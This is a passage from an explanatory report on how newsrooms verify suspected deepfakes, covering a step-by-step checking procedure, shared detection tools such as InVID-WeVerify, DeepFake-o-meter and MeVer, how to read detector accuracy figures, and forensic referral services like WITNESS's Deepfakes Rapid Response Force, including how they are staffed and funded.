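4. The checker runs a copy through the chosen detector, and through a watermark or provenance check if one is available. The checker logs the tool, the date and the exact result, even if it is inconclusive.
5. The reporter contacts the people concerned on numbers that the team already had. The reporter also looks for the earliest post, other recordings of the same event, and evidence of place and date.
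6. The editor repeats the most important checks from the log and asks whether the finding would stand without the detector's score. If it would not, the team does not call the file genuine or fake in its own voice.
7. The editor marks the file as genuine, fake, wrongly described or unresolved. The editor then decides whether to publish, considering how far the file has spread, how much harm it could do and whether a report would amplify it.
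8. If the team publishes, the article explains how it checked the file. Trusting News' *As AI images flood the internet* recommends this because anyone online can simply claim to have verified a picture.
9. The team keeps the file and the log. Every three months, and after any major software update, it repeats the tests from step 1.

At Full Fact, the reviewer repeats nearly everything, and step 6 is a reduced version of that review. It should catch a wrong date or a misread score but is less likely to catch a source the reporter was wrong to trust. Someone on duty alone can do steps 2 to 5 and hold the finding until a colleague has reviewed the log.

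## Shared software: browser extensions and multi-detector websites

Much of this procedure is the same in every newsroom. Somebody has to download the video from a social media site, find a detector that accepts the file and keep the detector working. If 50 newsrooms each have their own download program, 50 people have to make the same repair when Facebook changes its pages, whereas one developer could repair a shared program for all of them. Sharing also spreads the cost of fast computers and lets one group test new detectors before the others rely on them.

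The InVID-WeVerify browser extension puts about 20 verification tools in one menu. The French news agency AFP launched it with partners in 2017 and has extended it through three EU-funded projects. The last, vera.ai, ended in 2025. Ten new versions of the extension came out between March 2024 and August 2025, according to *AI-enhanced Verification Tools for Professionals/DBKF final release and integration with AI platforms* (Teyssou, Porcellini and colleagues, 2025). The extension is free, and AFP plans to keep maintaining it.

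### What runs in the browser and what leaves it

Some of the tools work entirely on the user's computer. Others need more computing power, so the extension sends the file or link to a server run by one of AFP's partners. The table combines Teyssou and colleagues' description with the investigative journalism group Bellingcat's guide *InVID*, which was last checked in October 2025.

| Tool | Where it runs | Registered account needed |
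|---|---|---|
| Magnifier, metadata and C2PA readers | Browser | No |
| Reverse image search | Outside search engines | No |
| Video keyframes, forensic filters | Partners' servers | No |
| Detectors for AI-generated images and face-swapped video | Partners' servers | Yes |
| Voice-clone detector from the company Hiya | Outside server | Yes |

Requests to partners pass through another server, which holds the access keys and records errors. These records show the developers whether a partner's detector has stopped working, or whether users keep pasting the link to a post when the tool needs the link to an image.

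According to Bellingcat, the video detector's operators keep frames for 30 days to improve the model, while the voice-clone service stores no audio after the analysis. The Media & Learning Association's *vera.ai* advises against using either tool for sensitive material or anything that could identify a source. It describes most of the other tools as running locally or searching outside engines, but the keyframe and forensic-filter tools also use partners' servers. A tool that doesn't require a login may therefore still send a file off the computer.

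Registration for the advanced tools is free but requires a professional email address and approval, so a small organisation should apply before it needs them. AFP reserves these tools for journalists, fact-checkers, investigators and researchers, and has also admitted human rights defenders. Teyssou, Porcellini and colleagues (2025) write in *Evaluation report* that access is restricted to stop people from testing fakes against the detectors and to keep the computing load manageable. By October 2025 the advanced tools had 1,388 registered users.

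### Why AFP held back its most sensitive detectors

AFP released new image detectors in stages, first to developers, then to the project's partners, and finally to selected outside users. The main concern was false alarms.

Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, tested the project's detectors on 2,691 images, half of them fake. The table shows results for five detectors, counting an image as flagged if it scored 70% or more.

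| Detector | Fakes caught | Genuine images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LDM | 20% | 2% |
| ITW RINE | 53% | 3% |
| ITW SPAI | 55% | 6% |
| DINO-multiGen | 65% | 5% |
| B-Free | 66% | 14% |

When the evaluation report came out, LDM was the main detector available to the extension's users. A flag from it was good evidence, since 94% of the images it flagged in this test were fake. But it missed four fakes in five, and about 45% of the images it did not flag were fake too. A low score therefore said almost nothing. (AFP planned to release more sensitive detectors once it had investigated their false alarms, and the extension has had updates since.)

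Donald Trump claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to enlarge the crowd in a photo of her 2024 rally in Detroit. Other footage disproved the claim. One of the project's experimental detectors wrongly flagged a copy of the photo as AI-generated. A separate American academic project made the same mistake publicly, causing confusion for 24 hours before a human reviewer's check led to a retraction.

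AFP had not released the experimental detector, so users of the extension got a low score. The Observers, a verification team at the broadcaster France 24, cited that score as a sign that the photo was unlikely to be AI-generated. They were right about the photo, but AFP had designed the tool to help expose fakes, not to confirm that pictures are authentic.

Testers also found that image format affected the detectors' results. News sites often convert photos to WebP, a space-saving format that the project's older detectors had not been trained on. Several genuine news photos in WebP produced false alarms. When AFP converted known fakes from JPEG to WebP, their scores consistently fell, often below the 70% threshold.

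### One detection, many newsrooms

These detectors also work less well as a picture circulates and loses detail. AFP and its partners examined hundreds of copies of several AI-generated images, many connected with the war in Gaza, and got substantially better results with the earliest copies Google had indexed.

If a detector gives an image a score of 70% or more, the service stores the result. Since October 2024, the extension has also shown that result when somebody later submits a similar picture that gets a low score. A newsroom with a poor copy from WhatsApp can therefore benefit if another newsroom has already found and submitted a better one.

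A false alarm spreads in the same way. Teyssou and colleagues say this problem is only partly resolved. Two newsrooms might each report that the extension flagged a picture, and readers would think there had been two detections when there was only one. A team that sees a stored result should note in its log that the result came from another copy of the picture, and run its own check on the best copy it can find.

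### What the Verification Assistant adds

A reporter who opens the extension for the first time has to choose among some 20 tools. The Verification Assistant, a part of the extension run by the University of Sheffield, makes some of those choices. The user pastes a link to an article or post, and a server extracts the text, images, videos and links. It sends them to several services at once and puts the results on one page:

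- Earlier fact-checks of similar text or images.
- Warnings about linked websites and accounts that other organisations have listed as unreliable.
- A list of suitable tools for each picture or video, which the user can then open.
- An analysis of the text, including whether a machine probably wrote it and whether it uses persuasion techniques.

The last of these is the least relevant to a suspicious recording, and its quality varies. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* reports the classifiers' F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms and equal 1 for a perfect tool. The subjectivity classifier scored between 0.74 and 0.87, depending on the language. The persuasion technique classifier averaged only 0.24 when all 23 techniques counted equally.

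The Assistant also depends on extracting content from web pages. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* reports that 31% of the 18,106 requests in 2025 ended in an extraction error. Some users may have pasted bad links, but social media sites also change their code or block extraction tools. The developers now run automatic tests that warn them when extraction stops working. If the Assistant can't get a picture or video, it shows instructions for downloading the file and uploading it by hand.

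### How many people use the extension, and what they think of it

The published user figures for the whole extension are larger but harder to interpret. Teyssou (2022), in *Vera.ai*, reported more than 80,000 weekly active users. By September 2025 the number was 150,000 a week, according to Teyssou and colleagues, who took it from the Chrome Web Store. *Completing vera.ai*, by the German broadcaster and project partner Deutsche Welle, reports more than 160,000 people a week in early 2026. The Media & Learning Association puts the figure at around 100,000 a month.

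The developers present their figures as active users, not total installations since 2017, but they don't explain what the store counts as activity. It may include people who have the extension switched on but never open it. The extension's most widely used feature, the keyframe service, splits a video into still pictures for reverse image searches. It received about 5,500 requests a month. Even if each request came from a different person, that would be less than 4% of 150,000 users. This count excludes tools that run in the browser, but clearly not all 150,000 users check videos every week.

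AFP launched a survey of opinions on the extension in June 2025 at Global Fact, the fact-checkers' annual conference. Teyssou and colleagues report 72 responses. On a scale from 1 to 5, respondents rated the extension 4.18 for ease of use, 3.94 for overall satisfaction and 3.83 for trust in its results. The keyframe tool got the highest rating of any feature, at 4.44. The Assistant got 3.56, the AI image detector 3.44 and the deepfake video detector 3.22.

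The respondents therefore liked the shared toolbox more than the detectors in it. This fits fact-checkers' older complaint that genuine videos with false descriptions give them more trouble than deepfakes. Keyframes help with such videos because they can be used to find where a video first appeared. The results probably make the extension look better than it should, because the respondents chose to answer and many came from large organisations such as Al Jazeera and AFP itself.

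The developers changed how the image detector displays its results in response to user feedback. In an early survey of 30 people, mainly fact-checkers, the detector scored 0.97 for usefulness but −0.05 for clarity, on a scale from −3 to 3. Users had trouble reading a coloured bar borrowed from another tool. The developers replaced it with a gauge in traffic-light colours and a short written conclusion, because they had noticed that people often skim the screen and miss the explanations.

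Another 52 people, including journalists and researchers, tested prototypes and discussed them with the developers. None of this work measured whether newsrooms using the extension reach more correct findings than those that don't.

### DeepFake-o-meter: the user chooses

Multi-detector websites concentrate on one step, running the file through detectors. DeepFake-o-meter, a free site from the University at Buffalo, offers detectors that researchers at universities and companies have published as open-source code. Most reporters couldn't install these programs themselves, because each needs its own software environment. In *DeepFake-o-meter v2.0*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2024) explain that they put each detector in a separate container with everything it needs and ran them all on a server with eight graphics processors.

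A user creates an account, confirms an email address and uploads a file. Ordinary accounts are limited to 30 submissions a day. The site accepts WAV, MP3 and FLAC audio, so the reporter would still have to convert the mayor's voice message. The user can add information about the file and decide whether researchers may use it.

Next the user picks one or more detectors. The 2024 version offered 18, and the team added five more in November 2025. The server queues submissions and gives priority to people who have submitted less often, so that one heavy user can't block everyone else. An image or audio detector took about 30 seconds on average and a video detector about 90. Each detector returns its own probability that the file is fake, with a link to the research behind it. According to Ju and colleagues, the site does not merge these probabilities into one verdict.

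Choosing a detector is hard because some of the video detectors look for swapped faces and others for lips altered to match new audio. If a reporter uses a face-swap detector on a lip-synced video, a low score is weak evidence that the video is real. The site links to each detector's paper and code, but few reporters have time to read them on deadline. Ju and colleagues planned to test the detectors on real-world files and give users more guidance.

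Only usage counts are available for the DeepFake-o-meter site. Between February and June 2024, 445 people submitted 4,091 tasks, or about nine each. Two-thirds of registered users had Gmail addresses, so not all users can be identified as journalists or members of the public. The site lists fact-checks by AFP and the Indian outlet Vishvas News that used it, and in January 2026 it had an invitation to a one-minute user survey. It carries a warning that its detectors are research prototypes whose results may be inaccurate or inconsistent.

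### MeVer: one score from five detectors

The MeVer service, built by the Greek research centre CERTH with partners, makes all these choices for the user. It checks images and videos for manipulated faces. Baxevanakis, Kordopatis-Zilos and colleagues (2022), in *The MeVer DeepFake Detection Service*, describe what happens after somebody submits a link to a video:

1. The service gives the request a job number, so the user doesn't have to keep a connection open, and downloads the video. If it has analysed the same link recently, it can return the stored result.
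2. It divides the video into shots, takes up to 64 frames from each and finds the faces.
3. It groups similar faces together and drops groups that appear in fewer than 20% of a shot's frames, since many of these are not really faces.
4. Five detectors score every remaining face, and the service averages their scores.
5. It averages each group's scores within a shot. The highest group score becomes the score for the shot, and the highest shot score becomes the score for the video.

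Taking the highest score makes sense because a forger may alter only one face in one shot, but it also gives a long video more chances to produce a false alarm. If each genuine shot had an independent 2% chance of a high score, a video with 20 shots would have a 33% chance of at least one. In AFP's tests, one false alarm probably came from heavily compressed faces in the background. Users can open each shot to see which face caused the score, and reporters should do this before quoting the overall number.

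In 2022 the service had a balanced accuracy of between 70% and 85% on three research collections. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of fakes and the share of genuine files identified correctly. The service did best on a collection that had supplied training data for one of its five detectors. On videos that transferred one person's expressions to another's face, it reached only 58% to 59%, little better than guessing. Averaging the five detectors could not solve this, because their training data contained no such videos. The extension has since switched to a newer video model.

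Baxevanakis and colleagues also found that running a service involved more than detection. Their first download program fetched videos at about 50 kilobytes a second, so a 10-megabyte file took three and a half minutes. A different program cut this to about 15 seconds. Websites sometimes slowed or blocked their server, and downloads from Facebook rarely worked without a login. They had paid little attention to error messages during their research, but users of a public service need to know why a check failed.

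The MeVer team kept the code private and gave only trusted partners access to the service, both for security and because it couldn't afford the computers to handle unlimited traffic. When the team attacked its own detectors with full knowledge of how they worked, the strongest attack reduced the service's accuracy to 50%. Most journalists who use MeVer's detectors do so through the extension or Truly Media.

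### Sharing findings as well as tools

Truly Media is a website where teams verify material together. ATC, a Greek software company, developed it with Deutsche Welle. Journalists save posts, pictures and videos in a shared folder, assign items to colleagues, work through a checklist and mark each item as pending, unclear, verified or fake. It would work well for the log in the minimum procedure, because it would keep the reporter's notes, the detector's result and the editor's decision in one place.

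It also includes several of the project's detectors. The synthetic speech detector shows a waveform with colours marking the parts that are more likely to be artificial, and users can replay those parts at a quarter of normal speed. One improvement for teams lets a user lock a checklist before editing it, so that two people working at the same time don't overwrite each other's work.

Truly Media is a commercial product for medium-sized and large media companies, and Reuters uses it. Teyssou and colleagues expressly exclude small media and fact-checking organisations from its target group. A small fact-checker in Europe may still get access through the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), a network whose members can use the platform.

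The Database of Known Fakes is open to everyone and collects published fact-checks, so a newsroom can find out whether somebody has already investigated a claim or picture. In August 2025 it contained about 190,500 claims from more than 50 sources, including over 70% of the organisations approved by the International Fact-Checking Network. Users can search by text or by similar image, and translate a search into other languages. The Verification Assistant searches the database automatically.

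For an old fake that has resurfaced, the database is better than a detector because it gives the reporter an explanation, often with links to the evidence, instead of a score to interpret. It will usually have nothing on a new recording of a local mayor. Its coverage is also uneven, since AFP and the American site Snopes supplied about a third of the claims, while Africa Check supplied 3%.

Small organisations can contribute to the database as well as search it. The database imports some of its claims through a Google service that reads ClaimReview, a standard set of labels that publishers can add to a fact-check. A team that adds these labels makes its articles easier for others to find. The database's future is less certain than the extension's. The database's developer, the Bulgarian company Ontotext, plans to keep a public version with selected content, mainly to demonstrate its technology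 to customers.

### When several detectors disagree

DeepFake-o-meter may give a user six scores for one picture, and TrueMedia.org, another free site, offered 16 detectors in 2024. Someone who opens several commercial detectors in different tabs also has several scores to reconcile. Whether the extra scores help depends on how the user combines them.

Suppose six detectors each wrongly flag 5% of genuine files. If their errors are independent, all six would pass about 74% of genuine files (0.95⁶). A reporter who treats a flag from any detector as a warning would therefore doubt the other 26%.

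Requiring several detectors to agree seems to solve the problem. The table's second column shows how rare false alarms become, and the third shows how many fakes the detectors still catch as a group.

| Detectors that must flag the file | False alarms, errors independent | Fakes caught, errors independent | False alarms, errors concentrated on poor copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 6 | 26% | 99.9% | 15% |
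| At least 2 of 6 | 3% | 99% | 8% |
| At least 4 of 6 | 0.01% | 74% | 2% |

These results look too good because real detectors tend to fail on the same files. The last column assumes that one genuine file in ten is a badly compressed copy. Each detector wrongly flags 41% of those copies and 1% of the other genuine files, so its overall false-alarm rate is still 5%. At least two detectors wrongly flag 8% of genuine files, compared with 3% if their errors were independent, and 78% of the badly compressed copies. At least four flag the same genuine file about 200 times as often as they would if their errors were independent.

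Such overlap is likely because many of the detectors were trained on similar data. Four of the six image detectors that Ju and colleagues describe were trained partly or entirely on pictures made by ProGAN, an image generator from 2017. Four of MeVer's five detectors were trained on the same collection of videos. If the training data lacks a kind of fake, several detectors may miss it together, and their agreement will look like strong evidence that the file is genuine.

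NewsGuard's test of 15 authentic photos shows the opposite problem, false alarms. ScamAI made six, ZeroGPT three, AI or Not one, and Hive and Sightengine none. NewsGuard's figures don't show whether the detectors flagged the same photos, so someone who ran all five and believed the most alarming result would have doubted between six and ten of the 15 photos (40% to 67%). Someone who used only Hive would have doubted none, although Hive missed many fakes in other tests.

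The InVID-WeVerify gauge also shows the highest score from its image detectors, so adding a sensitive detector can make it wrongly flag more genuine images. If AFP had opened all five detectors in Viginum's test to its users, the gauge would have wrongly flagged at least 14% of the genuine images, the rate for B-Free alone, and possibly as many as 30%.

Averaging gives a single extreme score less influence. It works best when the same team has built the detectors and put their scores on a common scale, as in MeVer. A reporter who averages percentages from different companies may be combining numbers that mean different things. Developers can also train another program to decide how much weight to give each detector, but, as with calibration, they need labelled files like those newsrooms will receive.

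A simpler option for a small team is to decide what to do if two detectors disagree when it chooses and tests them. If both must flag a file, the team should count how often both are wrong about the same test recording. Keeping the log matters even more with several tools, because someone who tries six websites and reports only the one that confirms a suspicion is much more likely to raise a false alarm.

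A different kind of evidence, such as a watermark check, usually helps more than another similar detector. A keyframe search may even find the original video used to make the fake, and the newsroom can then show that original to readers.

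## Shared expertise: sending difficult cases to forensic specialists

Some files remain unresolved after a reporter has tried several detectors and looked for an earlier copy. Leaked phone calls are a common example because there is no picture to search for. As anlen and Wojciak point out, fact-checkers often have little except AI detection to go on with such recordings, and poor sound makes detectors less reliable. A referral service lets fact-checkers send the file to outside forensic specialists, who examine it and return a written assessment.

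WITNESS launched its Deepfakes Rapid Response Force in March 2023 and describes it in *Our Work on AI* as the first global mechanism of its kind. WITNESS had found that journalists and activists lacked access to forensic experts, and that the available tools were often unreliable and their results hard to interpret, according to its *Deepfake Rapid Response Force*. The force's specialists come from research and commercial companies. They donate their time and skills, according to Gregory (2023) in *When AI can fake reality, who can you trust?*, a talk transcribed by The Singju Post.

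### Which cases the Force takes

The Force serves journalists, fact-checkers and human rights groups, and WITNESS advises them to try ordinary verification first. The Force analyses "some of the most difficult" cases, according to WITNESS's *Expression of interest*, a form for people who wanted to join as contributors or experts. In the form, WITNESS promised a reply in early 2024 and warned that expansion would depend on resources and partners' capacity. A newsroom that wants to use the Force should therefore make contact well before it has an urgent case.

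WITNESS also considers the stakes. It set up the Force for content that could contribute to violence or affect democracy and human rights. A recording in which Sudanese commanders seem to order attacks on civilians qualifies. The invented clip of a mayor discussing a building contract might be just as hard to analyse, but WITNESS could easily give priority to cases like the Sudanese one.

During the pilot, about 40 experts analysed dozens of clips, and the Force chose six high-impact cases for deeper investigation, according to the investigative journalism network GIJN. WITNESS has published percentages for later cases but no total. Figures from one partner suggest there have been few. Recod.ai, an AI laboratory at the University of Campinas in Brazil, received 20 suspect videos in 2025 and analysed about ten with WITNESS in the first months of 2026, according to Pesquisa FAPESP's *IA contra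 fake news* (2026). WITNESS calls its assessments timely but gives no typical turnaround time.

WITNESS (2026) reports that about a third of the cases involve people denying real events or recordings, or insisting that nobody can know what is real. One involved a genuine speech by a Ghanaian vice-presidential candidate. These cases are harder than fakes because a specialist can point to traces of AI but can't show that a recording hasn't been manipulated at all.

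### How the specialists examine a file

Even organisations with their own verification software sometimes need outside specialists. In March 2026, journalists at AFP, which maintains the InVID-WeVerify extension, asked for help with a video of a supposed bomb explosion at the port of Haifa, Israel. WITNESS passed the request to Recod.ai, where a doctoral student, Mateus de Padua Vicente, ran the video through several tools.

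The laboratory's software could analyse only still images, so Vicente had to examine the video frame by frame. The smoke looked too smooth, and its lighting didn't match the position of the sun. The buildings behind it were blurred, and the picture also blurred at the moment of the explosion. His report identified the frames most likely to be artificial and concluded that the video was probably fake. AFP could look at those frames and judge his reasons for itself, which it could not have done with only a score.

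Another file from WITNESS appeared to show Lebanon's president, Joseph Aoun, suggesting that he planned to criminalise Hezbollah. One of the laboratory's tools, which analyses facial biometrics, pointed to unnatural facial movements and a watch that changed model during the video. A second tool found distortions in a flag. The two tools found separate faults, which is better evidence than two high scores based on the same fault.

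The Force can also ask several teams to look at a file. Its members use their own judgement, and their methods differ a good deal. For a recording in which the Bolivian businessman Marcelo Claure allegedly discussed his influence over the media, one team made an AI version of his voice and compared the two. Wojciak and anlen also describe how a native Spanish-speaking linguist helped confirm that a supposed recording of Evo Morales was authentic by studying its speech rhythms and grammar.

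A second team adds less if it uses the same kind of software as the first. Tech Policy Press reports that several teams had the same problem when they examined a video of the bombing of Tehran's Evin prison: their detectors were built for footage of people.

When results conflict, the specialists turn to other evidence. In 2024, social media posts claimed that a photo showed a Ukrainian soldier making a Nazi salute. AI detectors gave mixed results, so the teams traced related accounts, looked for images in a similar style and used other image analysis tools. They concluded that the photo was authentic. But the soldier was balancing on his prosthetic limbs, not saluting, according to an Associated Press fact-check cited by WITNESS.

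In the cases that WITNESS analysed, detection tools failed to give a reliable result 36% of the time. Experts used additional methods, including metadata analysis and human examination of the content, in 33% of all the cases.

Specialists sometimes can't reach a conclusion, as happened with poor recordings from Nigeria, Uganda and Venezuela. Some experts decline files whose quality is too low. Detectors were no use on a poor-quality video that supposedly showed the president of the Philippines snorting cocaine. A newsroom that gets no firm answer from specialists at least knows that a confident score from a free website deserves little trust.

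The clearest benefit of human review comes from a recording of Ghana's president that circulated before the country's 2024 general election. A Force team's detector flagged it as AI-made, but the team's experts recognised the flag as a false alarm. A newsroom that had only the detector might have told voters that a genuine recording of their president was fake. (anlen and Wojciak call the item an audio recording here but a video elsewhere.)

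They do not explain what the experts noticed, and one case cannot show how often experts correct a detector or wrongly overrule it. Even the trained investigator in Rettinger and colleagues' test was sometimes wrong to disagree with a tool. Human review also isn't always possible. Some of the Force's experts chose not to watch extremely graphic footage from a human rights group. Several tools gave consistent results on that footage, but nobody could check those results in the usual way.

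### An assessment that a fact-checker can use

WITNESS rewrites the experts' technical findings in language that fact-checkers can follow. It explains how the teams reached their result and what might have affected it, such as compression or background noise. This matters most when tools give conflicting results, since a fact-checker who received only the majority result would not know about the conflict.

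Some fact-checkers want specialists to explain their reasoning even when the answer seems obvious. A suspected deepfake of Burkina Faso's leader, Ibrahim Traoré, had clear signs of manipulation, but fact-checkers still asked for a detailed analysis to show their readers. Such explanations partly address the complaint that nobody can explain a detector's score of 70%, although readers still can't repeat tests that use restricted software.

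The specialists' difficulties suggest what a small organisation should send with a file:

- The earliest copy it can find, with a note of where the copy came from.
- The exact question. In a Georgian case, fact-checkers asked whether AI had made a recording of a senior clergyman and also whether he was really the speaker. A human impersonator would leave no traces of AI.
- Genuine recordings of the same person, for voice comparison.
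- A transcript, with notes on the dialect and the local context.
- The deadline, and what the organisation will publish if the result is inconclusive.

The sender should also ask who will receive the file. Several teams, including commercial companies, may see it, which puts a confidential source at greater risk than a single upload would.

### India's public tipline

India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit took a more open approach, letting anyone forward a voice note or video to its WhatsApp tipline and ask whether AI had made all or part of it. The Misinformation Combat Alliance, whose members include fact-checking organisations, set up the unit and opened the tipline with Meta on 25 March 2024, shortly before the national election. The tipline supported English, Hindi, Tamil and Telugu, with help from fact-checkers, companies and digital laboratories, according to DT Next's *MCA, Meta partner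 to launch WhatsApp tipline to detect deepfakes in India*.

A public tipline can receive files from private groups before any journalist has seen them, and a small newsroom doesn't need to join a network to use it. But staff must sort through everything that arrives, including jokes and duplicates, before specialists see the difficult files. The Force leaves most of that sorting to the fact-checkers who submit cases. A tipline that checks only for AI can also mislead people who submit a genuine video with a false description.

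*MCA's WhatsApp tipline trusted to combat AI-generated misinformation*, an early account of the tipline, reports that it had received hundreds of messages. That number measures demand, but not how many senders got a correct answer in time to use it.

It is uncertain whether anyone at the unit still answers messages in December 2026. Meta's *MCA’s WhatsApp Helpline* (2024) gives the tipline's number in an update from April 2024, and the World Economic Forum (2024) described the service as active that August. An Indian newsroom should send a test file before including the tipline in its procedure.

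### A Brazilian force for the 2026 election

WITNESS's first regional version of the Force launched in Brazil on 24 September 2026, ten days before the first round of the general election and a month before the runoff. WITNESS's *News and Events* describes a group of Brazilian fact-checkers and forensic experts who would try to detect manipulated media before it could distort the vote. Local experts should help with a weakness of the global Force, whose specialists sometimes lacked the language or context to question a detector's result.

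Earlier in the year, the fact-checking organisation Aos Fatos identified at least 50 TikTok videos of invented voters giving street interviews and testimonials about two presidential candidates, Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro. The videos had millions of views. Lupa, another Brazilian fact-checker, counted 1,423 AI-made election posts between 16 August and 24 October, or about 20 a day. The Rio Times' *Brazil Study Finds 1,423 AI Election Posts* (2026) reports that 54% had no label.

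Few of those posts would have needed a referral, because Lupa had already identified them as AI-made. But sending even one in 20 to a laboratory would have meant about 70 cases in ten weeks, compared with the 20 suspect videos Recod.ai received in all of 2025.

The number of files the Brazilian force received and its conclusions about them are not public. WITNESS posted four more notices on its news page by 4 December, but none was about the force's results. It is therefore too early to say whether the regional version worked better than the global one, or whether ten days was enough time for newsrooms to learn to use it before the first vote.

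### How long a case takes when specialists are busy

A case from Brazil's 2018 election shows how slow forensic work can be. After an attacker stabbed the presidential candidate Jair Bolsonaro, a clip spread in which a voice like his said he wanted to end "this theatrical act". Alessandra Monnerat, a fact-checker at the newspaper Estadão, received more than 600 requests to check it on the day of the stabbing. She suspected a hoax at once, but she and audio specialists needed nearly three days to gather the evidence, according to Columbia Journalism Review. The clip drew nearly 60,000 views on YouTube in its first few days. Monnerat then sent the finding to 24 other Brazilian outlets.

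Part of any delay is the analysis itself, and part is waiting for specialists to finish other cases. The waiting grows sharply as a team approaches its limit. Suppose a team can assess ten cases a day on average. Cases arrive at random, some take longer than others, and the team deals with them in order. A standard model of such a queue gives the average time from arrival to finished assessment, W, in days:

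W = 1 / (μ − λ)

Here, μ is the number of cases the team can handle in a day and λ is the number that arrive. With eight arrivals a day, a case takes half a day on average. A 19% increase in arrivals, to 9.5 a day, quadruples the average time to two days.

This happens because a busy team has few quiet spells in which to catch up. The team is busy for a share ρ = λ/μ of the time and has an average of ρ/(1 − ρ) unfinished cases, which is four when ρ is 80% and 19 when it is 95%. Dividing these averages by the number of cases arriving per day gives the average times above.

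| Arrivals a day | Average number of unfinished cases | Average time per case | Cases that take more than a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 days | 1% |
| 8 | 4 | 0.5 days | 14% |
| 9 | 9 | 1 day | 37% |
| 9.5 | 19 | 2 days | 61% |

If more than ten cases a day keep arriving, the backlog grows until arrivals slow down or somebody turns cases away. At 12 a day, a 30-day election campaign would leave about 60 unfinished cases, or six days' work.

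These numbers are illustrative, and Recod.ai's caseload is far smaller, but small teams face the same problem. If a doctoral student can assess one case a week and four arrive every five weeks, the average case takes five weeks, including time in the queue.

Real cases also tend to arrive in bursts, which makes delays worse than the model predicts and can overwhelm a service that copes easily in an ordinary week. On 26 August 2026, for example, a glacial collapse on the border between Nepal and Tibet caused floods that killed more than 1,380 people in Nepal. WITNESS reports that within hours social media filled with a mixture of real videos, AI-generated ones and old recordings of other disasters.

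Good sorting before referral therefore saves a lot of time. If fact-checkers resolve enough files themselves to cut arrivals from 9.5 to 8, the remaining cases take half a day instead of two. But they may filter out the wrong files, and a convincing fake that nobody doubts will never reach the specialists.

Getting several opinions on each file also reduces the number of files the teams can handle. Three teams that can each assess ten files a day can handle 30 if each file goes to one team, but only ten if all three examine every file. A service could save multiple opinions for cases in which the first team is unsure or a mistake could lead to violence. However, a team can be confident and wrong, so it makes sense to also send a second team some cases that seem clear.

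The newsroom with the mayor's voice message had three hours, so even the half-day average would be too slow. It could call the recording unresolved in that day's newsletter and update the story when the assessment arrives. For the Tulsa recording, an assessment the following week would have come after the vote. A referral is more useful for a story that can wait, or for a recording that people will still be arguing about weeks later.

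### Relying on donated time

Because the specialists donate their work, WITNESS can help organisations that could never hire a forensic laboratory. But a volunteer can decline a case or be busy when an election produces a rush of files. WITNESS also depends on donations, and in March 2026 it announced that it would benefit from a charity fundraiser by the foundation behind the technology company Proton. Gregory, who had led WITNESS and often spoke publicly about the Force, decided to step down in 2026, and an interim director took over in October.

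The laboratories also benefit from the cases, which Vicente calls a "living laboratory" because they expose faults that don't appear in academic test collections. After receiving noisy recordings from Sudan, India and Nigeria, some of the Force's teams updated their models to handle such audio better. This gives researchers a good reason to keep volunteering, but mainly when they can learn something new from a file. They may have little interest in a small newsroom's tenth compressed voice message, even if it matters a great deal to the newsroom's readers.

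## Who pays for shared tools and keeps them current

A shared detector loses value unless somebody keeps working on it, though it can look more durable than a volunteer-run service because developers build it once and everybody can use it. In July 2026 Hany Farid, who had built detection tools, said that deepfakes had become good enough to evade them, according to Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026).

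### Why a detector needs constant work

Aerin Kim led the machine-learning team at TrueMedia.org, a free detection site set up for the 2024 elections. In *From Deepfake Detection to AI Video Generation*, Kim describes a shortage of labelled fakes to train on as one of the team's biggest problems. The team used AI generators to make more, including faces in poor light and people of different ethnicities. Kim's lesson was that "you cannot detect what you can't generate". Each time an important new generator appears, somebody has to get access to it, produce or collect examples, and retrain the detector.

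Developers have to retest a detector after training it on new fakes, because the training can change its scores for older fakes and genuine files. anlen and Wojciak recommend rerunning cases with known answers and tracking accuracy over time. TrueMedia tested its models on user-submitted files that it had kept out of the training data. About 92% of the videos the models flagged were fake, but the models missed about a quarter of the fake videos.

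Computing is a further expense, especially for video, which typically has 25 or more frames a second. One of TrueMedia's commercial partners analysed every frame and was slow, while TrueMedia saved time by analysing a sample. The team also worked on an image detector that needed a lot of computing power and built a lighter version, but eventually found that a different model performed as well with much less computing.

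Other companies' decisions create work too. TrueMedia ran its models on OctoAI's servers until Nvidia bought OctoAI and the service closed. The team also had to keep its program for fetching social media files working with each platform's logins, limits and changes, and it gave up on YouTube because of the site's strict terms.

### One donor and 60,000 files

Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, founded TrueMedia. Uber co-founder Garrett Camp paid for its first year through his foundation, Camp.org. Development began in December 2023 and the first version took three months. The site opened to media organisations in April 2024 and to everyone that September. Users could paste a link to a social media post, and the site combined the results of its own models with those of partners' detectors. GeekWire's *AI nonprofit TrueMedia gets real with release of free deepfake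 detection tool* reports that the site helped expose a fake recording of a Ukrainian defence minister that Russian state media had broadcast.

About 15 people worked on the site, including volunteers and interns, according to the technology news outlet GeekWire. Kim writes that one unpaid engineer built all its infrastructure. GeekWire reports six in-house detection models, while Kim says eight were in use.

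TrueMedia analysed more than 60,000 images, videos and audio clips before it closed in January 2025. Etzioni said high maintenance costs were part of the reason. The group had considered raising more money or becoming a company, but neither fitted its charter, and he had always thought of it as a project for 2024. He also admitted that the "tsunami of disinformation" he had feared had not arrived, although he still thought society was unprepared for a large attack.

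The organisation's tax filing for 2024, which the website Siviq reproduces, shows where the money went.

| Expense | Amount | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries, benefits and payroll taxes | $1,149,606 | 43% |
| Fees for outside services | $675,183 | 25% |
| Office space | $192,958 | 7% |
| "Partners", with no further explanation | $187,529 | 7% |
| Information technology | $185,124 | 7% |
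| Advertising, travel and other costs | $285,130 | 11% |
| Total | $2,675,530 | 100% |

TrueMedia received about $3 million in contributions and earned $94,000 from deepfake detection, less than 4% of what it spent. Its assets at the end of the year would have covered about two months of spending at the same rate. Free servers alone would not have saved it, because it spent slightly more on office space than on information technology.

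Customers were hard to find. Kim recalls a pilot with a leading social media company, which set aside surprisingly little money for it, and concludes that large companies had not yet budgeted for deepfake detection. Newsrooms have much less to spend, so they were even less likely to replace a donor who gave millions.

### What the released code leaves undone

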